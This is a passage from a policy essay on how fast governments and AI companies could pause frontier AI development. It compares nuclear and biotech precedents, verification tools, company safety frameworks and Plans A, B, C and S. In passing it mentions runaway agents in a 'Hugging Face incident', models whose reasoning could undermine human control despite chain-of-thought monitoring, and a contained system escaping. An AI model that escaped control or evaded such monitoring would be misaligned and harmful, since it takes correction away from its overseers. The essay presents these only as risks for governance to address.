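Governments would do well to match that with AI, but the biologists had several advantages. They were few, most depended on public grants that the NIH could withhold, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. The guidelines never legally bound private companies, though most followed them anyway, and Congress debated several bills in 1977 but passed none. The biologists also knew they needed the pause to improve containment, and they could do that with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, whereas nobody has an equivalent for a misaligned AI system.

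### Nuclear treaties

Al Ramiah and colleagues model their proposed "Compute Pause Button" on nuclear non-proliferation and the ban on chemical weapons. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a September 2026 TechRadar article named after the employees' statement, security company owner John Strand compares the present to the atomic arms race. He notes that the nuclear powers eventually had to start talking about limits.

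The first attempt to put nuclear technology under international control failed. In June 1945, before anyone had tested a nuclear weapon, physicists on the American bomb project warned of an arms race. A year later Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed that a United Nations authority control all dangerous nuclear activity and that the United States give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. A UN commission endorsed the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, 38 months after Baruch's proposal, ending the American monopoly on which the plan depended.

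AI differs in that neither side has a monopoly to give up and private companies own most of the leading systems, but the argument about who should disarm first is much the same.

The test ban came closer to a pause. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, after an American explosion had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. In August 1958 the United States and Britain offered to negotiate a treaty. All three nuclear powers then stopped testing without a treaty, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963.

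The final stage of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty took only four months, from President Kennedy's announcement of new talks to the treaty's entry into force. Governments moved this quickly by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on how to inspect for them. The nuclear powers went on to carry out hundreds of tests underground, and a treaty that covers those tests too has been open for signature since 1996 but is still not in force. An AI agreement could similarly start with the largest data centres, which inspectors can find, and leave smaller ones for later. That would be quicker to negotiate, but the smaller data centres could matter more as algorithms improve.

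Ireland proposed a nuclear non-proliferation treaty in October 1958, the UN General Assembly backed the idea in December 1961, and the treaty took effect in March 1970. Most members had to forgo weapons they did not have, whereas an AI pause would require those in the lead to stop. Inspectors also had an easier job than they would with AI. The computing needed to reach a given AI capability shrinks threefold every year, while the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb does not, and a secret training run can look much like ordinary computing.

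### Rules within one country

Governments can move faster when they don't need a rival's consent. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations within 90 days. It was the quickest binding measure on frontier AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

California's legislature first considered a frontier AI safety bill in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, which took effect three months later. In the European Union, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of general-purpose models. Negotiators settled the rules for those models in December 2023, and companies had to start following them in August 2025.

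| Case | First warning or proposal | Decision | Binding effect | Months from decision to binding effect |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Recombinant DNA rules | June 1973 | February 1975 | June 1976 | 16 |
| Baruch Plan | June 1945 | June 1946 | Never | n/a |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1958 | October 1963 | 62 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | December 1961 | March 1970 | 99 |
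| US reporting order | No single date | October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 |
| California's SB 53 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | April 2021 | December 2023 | August 2025 | 20 |

Several of these dates are debatable, especially where they depend on what counts as a decision. If the decision on the test ban was Kennedy's announcement in June 1963, the lead time falls from 62 months to four. The table also leaves out most failed proposals, which makes governments look quicker than they are.

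With those reservations, 18 months seems about right for a national law that politicians have already agreed on. It is optimistic for a law that still needs a majority, and very optimistic for a treaty. The three AI measures require companies to report, assess and manage risks, but none of them limits capabilities. A rule that stopped companies from training models would meet more resistance.

Federal law could also block states from regulating AI. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the administration has proposed legislation that would override state AI laws without creating new regulators, though it had not become law as of July 2026. If Congress passed it without strong federal rules, the United States would lose one of its faster ways to act.

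### From the open letter to the employees' statement

No government imposed the moratorium that the 2023 open letter called for. By December 2026, 44 months had passed since the letter, longer than the biologists took to get from their first warning to binding rules.

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks for less but has more powerful supporters. Its signatories, now 1,386, include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asks only for American backing to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, and it contains no deadline or condition for using them.

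Some signatories explain this caution in personal comments. Ilya Sutskever writes that such measures work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks that the world must slow down to survive but that nobody is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Lawmakers can adopt a reporting system much faster if it already works.

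In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in protest at the pace of development, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing a few days later. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported the proposal, although Hassabis thought parts of it needed another look. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, favoured independent evaluators but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster.

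These endorsements were not an agreement to slow down. In his September essay, Amodei concedes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, so a government that wants companies to slow down together may have to give them permission first.

The US government did not want to pause AI development. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

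### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
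2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

None of this limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The closest the text comes to legal force is the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A company that publicly claimed to comply while ignoring the promises might break existing laws against deceiving customers, but that is weak enforcement. Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it only requires federal agencies to say "super intelligence"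 instead of "artificial intelligence".

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" Amodei called the Accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to consider the matter settled because the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

The Accord could still shorten the lead time for a later law. Auditors who already work inside the companies could start checking compliance with a binding rule sooner than newcomers. Whether they do depends on their access, and the Accord's requirement for an independent evaluator could mean anything from permanent employee-like access to a visit once a year. A company can also end voluntary access when it chooses. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for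 testing, around the time it was promising more outside scrutiny at home.

### China's response and the incident channel

China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown. TechRadar quoted Beijing as calling them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. According to White, he also said China had no plans to slow down.

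Beijing had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei writes in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the world, and he wants the United States to maintain export controls while it seeks China's cooperation. To a Chinese official, that can look like an offer to stop the race while America is ahead, much as the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow. American officials, in turn, suspect that China would agree to a pause and then cheat. An agreement would probably have to offer China something in return for stopping while behind.

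Chinese officials also see danger in AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in the same month that AI could threaten the Communist Party, including through cyberattacks. His concern differs from Amodei's fear of loss of control, but a government can support limits on dangerous AI for its own reasons.

Two weeks after the foreign ministry's rebuke, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements, which say the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The statements use different names for the technology, and neither mentions a limit, an inspection or a duty to report anything in particular. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also describes only a dialogue and a channel.

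ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable. EconoTimes reported that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert. Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems, but China's public summary did not list that subject.

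Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. This matters after the Hugging Face incident because the next group of runaway agents might break into a Chinese company. The channel could keep such an incident from becoming a crisis. So far, it helps with a pause only by giving officials who might one day negotiate a treaty a reason to meet.

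### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges strong AI legislation much more likely than before. It notes that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but finds little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

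A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Suppose Congress takes a year and Trump signs in January 2028. If the law took effect as quickly as California's, it would bind companies from April 2028. At the EU's pace, it would bind them from September 2029. Both dates fall before a closing date of December 2029 but after one of December 2027.

If Trump refuses to sign a law and Congress can't override him, it would have to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029. A law signed that month would take effect in April 2029 at California's pace and in September 2030 at the EU's, so only California's pace would meet the 2029 closing date. This assumes that a law limiting capabilities would take no longer to prepare than laws about reporting and risk management, which is probably too optimistic.

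The bill would also have to contain a limit. Amodei's outline for legislation includes one, a waiting period, but Congress could more easily pass the parts about audits and risk assessments. Passing only those parts would be a success for AI regulation and would make a later pause more likely, but it would not start one.

### What the public wants

Surveys show broad support for slowing AI, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023, YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", which 69% supported. Rethink Priorities (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, surveyed about 2,400 American adults and estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed one. That is still a two-to-one majority among those with an opinion, but the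 gap between the surveys suggests that many people had no firm view.

In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a prohibition, so its choice of questions deserves more suspicion than Gallup's.

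All four surveys predate the events of 2026, covered only Americans and included no question about what people would give up for a pause. A voter can favour slower AI and still care more about prices or health care, which would fit Transformer's finding that AI decided few votes. Politicians therefore seem able to support a slowdown without losing many votes, but few would lose their seats if they didn't.

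### Preparing verification in advance

Public support can't shorten the work of building inspection tools. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe three kinds. Technical tools would build limits into chips, for example by capping the computation a cluster can perform or requiring licence renewals. Traceability tools include a global register of chips, a record of each chip's owners and identity checks on buyers. Regulatory tools are export controls and limits on production. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these mechanisms, particularly changes to hardware, are not ready for use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but likewise find that some of the technology has yet to be built or properly tested.

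Nobody can give a reliable date for all of this, but the tools clearly differ in how long they would take:

- Evaluators can start within weeks if a company cooperates. Amodei promised them employee-like access on 12 September, and Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had it. METR already knew the company, so a new evaluator would probably need longer.
- Audited reports of compute use might take some months, since companies already keep records of the jobs they run. Auditors would need time to agree on what counts as capability research.
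- Location checks on chips might take about half a year after a law passes. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would have allowed 180 days for adding them to exported chips.
- Limits built into new chips would take years, because designing a chip and bringing it into production often takes two or three.

Even after factories start making the new chips, the old ones remain in use. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, chips with the new features would supply half of all compute after six months, 75% after a year and 94% after two. This is one of the few ways rapid growth makes enforcement easier. But in the earlier calculation, about 6,300 old chips were enough for a run of 10^26 operations in six months, so governments would have to register or buy back the old chips. A pause that stopped chip production would also stop their replacement.

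The ban on chemical weapons shows how much governments can do before a rule takes effect. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. In the meantime, a preparatory commission hired and trained inspectors, who began work within about two months of the treaty taking effect. Governments could make similar preparations for AI without first agreeing to a pause. They could register new chips as they leave the factory, test audit methods with companies that volunteer, and train inspectors at each other's older data centres. Most of these steps would also help enforce export controls or prevent theft.

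An international inspectorate is harder to prepare in this way, because the United States and China would have to let foreigners examine sites that also hold commercial and military secrets. Setting one up might take about four years, as with chemical weapons, if governments treat it as routine diplomacy. It could be much quicker if they act with more urgency.

### Whether a crisis would speed things up

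A disaster might make governments act faster. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow took eight months to agree on a hotline. The test ban treaty took twelve months, after years of fruitless talks. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, countries negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and brought it into force in six months.

After Chernobyl, governments agreed quickly to warn each other but took much longer to restrict a valuable industry. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants took effect only in October 1996, more than ten years after the accident. The response to the Hugging Face incident has followed the same pattern so far. Within about five weeks of OpenAI's full report, there was an incident channel with China and an accord on internal controls, but no limit on development.

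Growing dependence on AI, however, makes a pause harder. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking private funding at about $1.4 trillion. Many investors and employees would lose money in a pause, as would customers who had rebuilt their work around better models. The government is becoming a customer too, since Trump has launched an AI-powered website for federal services. Companies can also use their money to resist rules. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they call for in public. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit requirements in several states.

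Dependence on AI would obstruct some rules much more than others. A cap on research compute leaves existing products running and might even give customers more capacity, so customers have little reason to oppose it. Investors have a lot to lose because they are paying for future models. Dependence therefore probably slows a pause mainly through investors and companies, and less through the public that uses their products.

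A severe crisis could overcome that resistance, but the government would still need inspectors. In the earlier example, preparation cut the lead time from 18 months to 10. Suppose a crisis halves those 10 months but doesn't shorten the 8 months of preparation. If research fails in month 24, an unprepared government would have its rule in month 37 (24 + 8 + 5), a month after the closing date. A prepared government would have its rule in month 29.

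Counting on a crisis also assumes that a useful one happens first, meaning one frightening enough to change policy, mild enough to leave people in control, and clearly caused by AI. The Hugging Face incident met the last two conditions. A worse incident might instead convince each government that it needs stronger AI for its own defence, especially if officials think the other side caused it.

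## Fallback plans if alignment research fails

A government that wants to act before a crisis needs a plan that doesn't depend on one. AI companies have promised to stop development under certain conditions, and MIRI and the AI Futures Project have designed international halts to AI development. Others have worked out what to do if countries never agree to a halt. Most of these plans have to start before anyone could be sure that alignment research had failed, so anyone counting on that research needs to know how late each plan can start.

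### What the companies have promised

The fullest account of what should happen if alignment research fails is Anthropic's March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. In its most pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's role would then be to collect evidence that safety methods don't work and warn the world's institutions so they could prevent dangerous development. In a slightly better scenario, the world might halt AI progress while researchers kept working on the problem. Anthropic expected the signs of either scenario to be sudden and hard to spot, so it planned to assume it could be in one until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

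Amodei's promise in November 2026 that Anthropic "would stop" puts the burden of proof on those who favor stopping, because the company now continues until it comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Amodei would have to change his views a lot to believe that, since he thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices that developers and governments make. Someone who thinks this can always blame a failure on poor choices. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, and thinks no other view could justify Anthropic's strategy.

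Anthropic also warned in June that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The warning is compatible with Amodei's promise, since a company that was sure AI could not be made safe would have no reason to build it first. But a company that was only fairly worried could use the warning to justify continuing, and a series of partial failures in alignment research is more likely to leave people fairly worried than sure.

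AI companies' safety frameworks set out which capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it must do before it builds or releases a model that has them. In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop regardless of what others did. The new version still provides for a delay if Anthropic leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, but Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions are met.

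OpenAI's oldest promise to stop is in its 2018 charter, which says the company will stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise does not apply if OpenAI's own research fails. In November 2025, the company wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. That statement covers deployment but not training.

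OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a tripwire. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with a "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. One Critical threshold is a measurable rate of self-improvement. AI would have to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months. The commitment to halt is weakened because OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate and can relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly risky system without comparable protection. The test also takes months to complete, and AI would be improving five times as fast as in 2024 during that time.

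Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, allowed for pausing deployment or development if a model reached a dangerous threshold before the protections were ready. In 2025 the company added a threshold for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control even while another AI monitors their chain of thought, and it listed further research as the response. OpenAI has been describing this situation with Astra.

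Only OpenAI's policy among these includes a measurable test that would trigger a stop, and that test measures capability. None of the policies specifies an alignment research result bad enough to trigger one. A company could therefore learn that its best alignment method had failed without reaching any threshold in its own framework. The planted-error tests that Bowkis and colleagues suggest could provide such a trigger if a company set a pass mark and a date, and promised not to hand alignment research over to AI agents if reviewers fell short.

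Governments don't have to rely on the companies' promises. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. This shows that officials can act within weeks, at least against models already on sale. Lifland wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well. He expects bitter arguments over such decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risk well, but he would still rather have the government decide than let companies judge their own activities.

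### International halts and how they would end

The AI Futures Project uses "Plan S" for the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, and "Plan A" for its own proposal for an international slowdown. Neither is a fallback in the usual sense, because supporters want to act without waiting for alignment research to fail, on the grounds that nobody today knows how to build superintelligence safely.

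The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit training runs and unmonitored chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research on training with small, scattered groups of chips could be banned for making verification harder, even if the resulting models were harmless. Inspectors can count chips, but to find banned research they would need informants, interviews and knowledge of what leading researchers are working on. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

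A treaty is also the slowest plan to set up. The chemical weapons inspectorate took about four years. In the running example, where the closing date is month 36, a treaty that took four years would have to begin a year before the research bet. The AI Futures Project avoids part of this delay by proposing that the United States stop first and hold the talks during the pause.

Critics object that neither plan has a clear exit. MIRI's halt would last until AI development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe, and the AI Futures Project's would last until people know with high confidence how to make dangerous AI safe. An inspector couldn't check whether either aim had been met. wolajacy fears that a pause would turn into an AI winter. Some supporters would accept a pause without an end. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists "fortifying"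 a pause so that it can last indefinitely among its possible uses, alongside alignment research and ways of making humans more intelligent. He uses "Plan A" for any global pause, including MIRI's.

Grace's reply, that people will still want the technology later, doesn't help if nobody can agree that the condition for ending the halt has been met. The companies' frameworks have the same problem. If researchers can't say which result would show that alignment has failed, they can't easily define success either.

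To address fears that a pause would become permanent, negotiators could make an AI agreement lapse every five years unless its members renewed it. Members could then reconsider the pause if, as Carlsmith warns may happen, the case for restraint weakens as people learn more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a precedent by requiring its members to meet after 25 years and decide how long to continue it. In 1995 they chose to extend it indefinitely, which won't reassure anyone who fears a permanent halt. But a renewal clause would at least force governments to defend the pause again every five years.

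### Plan B, for when the talks fail

If talks fail and China is set on racing, Lifland would accept a slow restart, which is the AI Futures Project's Plan B. The United States would also try to slow China down to gain more time. The US government would have to control the pace of AI development at US companies, so it would need most of the same mechanisms as for a pause.

Every month of talks uses up time that Plan B needs. If China needs about a year to catch up, as the project expects, talks abandoned after eight months would leave a lead of about four months, and talks that lasted the full year would leave no lead. A government would have to set a deadline for the talks before entering them and be willing to keep it.

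Plan B also works partly against Plan A. To slow China down, the United States would need strong export controls before the talks failed. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei backs three bills, on export controls, congressional oversight of chip sales, and chip security. Chinese officials could reasonably see such laws as preparation for a race and put less trust in an offer to stop. But the controls might also persuade them that racing is hopeless. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so a government preparing Plan B should probably start with tools that an agreement would need anyway, such as a register of chips.

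### Plan C, for when the race continues

Alexander combines Plan B and most of the project's other plans for a world without a global pause into what he calls Plan C. It relies on companies that take the alignment problem seriously, or are "alignment-pilled" in his slang. The plan has four steps:

1. These companies get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When their models are on the brink of superintelligence, they agree among themselves to pause.
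3. They spend their joint lead on alignment research, with the help of those models.
4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned just before the nearest other company would release its own.

Alexander recalls that until about 2023, people who worked on AI safety mostly expected to need something like Plan C. After ChatGPT made the public take AI seriously, they put more effort into a global pause. He thinks they were right to do so but have now gone too far, and that some newcomers don't know Plan C was ever an option. He calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that can't agree on a pause in time.

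Lengthening the lead increases the time for alignment research more than proportionally, because part of any lead goes to tasks of fixed length. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving staff and compute to alignment takes two weeks, and that building the results into the superintelligent system, testing it and releasing it takes another month. A two-month lead then leaves half a month for research, while a six-month lead leaves four and a half months, or nine times as much.

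In Gan's first model, if a company moves all its capability compute to safety research, that research removes about 17% of the remaining hazard each month. The table uses that rate as well as slower and faster ones.

| Speed of alignment research during the pause | Risk at launch with a two-month lead (%) | Risk at launch with a six-month lead (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, because research has stalled | 50 | 50 |
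| Half of Gan's rate | 48 | 37 |
| Gan's rate | 47 | 26 |
| Three times Gan's rate | 41 | 5 |

Alexander wants to pause at the last moment because he expects research to benefit from models on the brink of superintelligence, so he is hoping for something like the bottom row. Even there, two months achieve little. In the top row, the companies have gained nothing, but under the plan they still launch because a competitor is about to. Plan C is therefore a fallback for failed diplomacy. If alignment research itself has failed, the plan only allows a final attempt at the same research.

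The table's figures, like Bostrom's late pause, also depend on the companies safely keeping a nearly superintelligent system while they study it. If the system had a 5% chance each month of escaping their control, the total risk at Gan's rate would be 46% with a six-month lead and 52% with a two-month lead. The two-month pause would then be slightly worse than launching at once.

The real lead may be shorter than either. A LessWrong user argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) that Anthropic is in effect already following Plan C. According to the user, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, will then pause to do alignment research, and would finish by gambling on a pivotal act, a single decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else. The user grants that this is one of the few fully worked-out plans anyone has, but expects Anthropic's lead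 to be less than a month, which in the example would leave no time for research.

A group of companies could have a longer lead than a single company, because its lead is measured against the closest company outside the group. StanislavKrym's post quotes Amodei saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every leading American developer joined, the group might have the six months in the example or somewhat more. If one stayed out, the group would have only its lead over that company. Persuading one more rival to join could therefore gain more time than months of faster work. Rivals' support for Amodei's September call is mildly encouraging, though agreeing that everyone should slow down is much easier than giving up a lead.

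How long the leader can pause depends on the rival's compute as well as the lead in months, as in Gan's model of two countries. When the pause ends, the first aligned superintelligence still has to make the second one safe or stop it. CA23 predicts a pivotal act for this reason, and such an act would be a grave step for a private company to take on its own authority.

The plan also encourages racing, because a company that expects to need a lead at the end has a reason to go faster now. If two companies each believe that they are the careful one, both will speed up, and neither will have much of a lead to use. Amodei rejects this description of Anthropic. He writes that by "race to the top" he means setting an example that competitors feel pressed to follow, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which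 encourages others to race, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

### A pause that a company can take back

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks one company could stop now without giving up the race for good. The company would announce that it had halted all frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capability research too. It would keep its staff and move them to alignment and products, then resume training if other companies didn't follow. This is the reverse of the conditional pause described at the start, in which a company continues until some event makes it stop.

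The company would define the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that suits every developer. It could strengthen the definition later with other companies and governments. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run was a step in this direction, but other capability research continued, and the company did not tie the length of the delay to its rivals' actions.

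Irving thinks a company's promise to pause later is no easier to obtain than a pause today, because the company would eventually have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals and their likely reactions, which companies seldom do. The history of the safety frameworks gives his view some support. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause was clear enough as written, but the company withdrew it before ever having to act on it.

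Irving's plan has a similar problem once the pause has begun. A company that stops must later decide whether anyone has followed. Rivals might slow down a little, or promise to stop next year, and the company's investors would want to treat any shortfall as a reason to resume. Fixing a date for the decision would help, but a rival that knew the date could wait for it. The pause might work best as an appeal to governments, which could then order the other companies to stop, but governments would need more than a few weeks to respond.

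The earlier example can show how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile. Suppose a company with a six-month lead stops for two months, nobody follows, and it returns to Plan C. If nothing it learned in those two months applies to later models, it has two and a half months of useful research left at the end, and the risk at Gan's rate rises from 26% to 35%. Suppose also that a lasting international pause would cut the risk to 7%, as a two-year pause does in Gan's example. The attempt is worthwhile if it has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to such a pause. If half of what researchers learn carries over to later models, a 19% chance is enough. If all of it carries over, a failed attempt doesn't raise the risk.

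The attempt would use up all of a two-month lead, but with a lead that short, Plan C was worth only about three percentage points. The attempt would then need a 7% chance of success if the rival that took over was no more dangerous, or 25% if the rival's launch carried a 60% risk. So a company that expects to have hardly any lead at the end, as CA23 predicts for Anthropic, has less to lose by stopping now than one that is far ahead, unless it strongly distrusts its rivals.

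The table sets out what each plan would require.

| Plan | Trigger | Who acts | What it needs in advance | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's promise | Anthropic stops believing that anyone can build AI safely | Anthropic | Willingness to accept the evidence | Before it trains a system it can't control |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | A model reaches a Critical capability | OpenAI | Reliable capability tests | When a test shows the capability |
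| MIRI's agreement (Plan S) | None; it should start now | A coalition led by the US and China | Chip tracking, inspectors, political will | While inspectors can still find enough of the chips |
| Plan A | None; it should start now | The US first, then other countries | Power to halt American companies, verification | While the US lead is long enough for talks |
| Plan B | Talks fail and China is set on racing | The US government | Control over the pace at home, ways to slow China | Before China catches up |
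| Plan C | Models on the brink of superintelligence, and no global pause | The leading companies | A joint lead, strong alignment teams, secure containment | About six weeks before rivals catch up, in the example |
| Irving's pause | None; a company can start any day | One company | A date for reviewing it, work for its staff | While there is still enough lead for others to respond |

### The quarrel over stopping alone

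Irving was replying to Alexander's attack on a position Alexander called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". By Alexander's definition, its supporters think careful companies must stop even if everyone else races on, worried employees should resign even from alignment jobs at the best company, and a worried country should restrict AI even if its rivals don't. He objects that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

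Alexander objects because the people most likely to listen are the ones Plan C depends on. If the most careful company stops, a less careful one takes the lead. If the alignment researchers resign, nobody will be there to use the lead well. He would accept some of that loss for a real chance of a global pause, but he thinks SURA adds very little to that chance and may even reduce it. Irving thinks Alexander is attacking the weakest version of unilateral pausing, and says Alexander admits this deep in his essay.

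*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is harsher in tone but concedes more. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the remaining hope lies in Plan C, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He doesn't accept that the two plans compete so directly, because public awareness, better verification and companies that understand alignment would each help both, although not equally. He also thinks that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but that some people can campaign for a stop while others prepare for the race.

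Mowshowitz is sure that resignations work when people explain why they left. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic a few days before Amodei's first essay on pacing. This is weak evidence for Mowshowitz's view, because more than a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed the July statement and Amodei gives other reasons for changing his mind.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, joined the argument four weeks later with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), which tests Plan C against a principle from Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander used to recommend "asymmetric weapons", methods such as honest argument that work better for people who are right, unlike violence, which works equally well for everyone. Buterin thinks Plan C is like violence in this respect, because any group that believes it is the good side can decide to build the dangerous technology first.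 He sees little practical difference between Plan C and the cruder view that America must win, and he has some sympathy for the Chinese laboratories that see themselves on the wrong side of both. He claims only medium confidence in these views.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one, but sees no reason to demand that the better side surrender if bargaining fails. Similarly, he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army, and wouldn't want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

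Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the most important point. In one of his own comparisons, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a second militia arms itself to seize power first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would be unlikely to thank the militia. In another, one country collects enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction because it has learned that a second country is doing the same.

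The two sets of comparisons differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not put the rest of the world at risk, whereas the winner of an AI race could still cause the disaster it raced to prevent. Which set fits better depends partly on how much safer the careful company's system would be. Alexander's analogies would be fairly apt if its launch carried a 5% risk and the rival's carried 60%, which might be the case after a very productive six-month pause. In Carlsmith's example the risks are 50% and 60%, which makes the careful side look much more like Pace's second militia.

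### Disagreements of fact and of ethics

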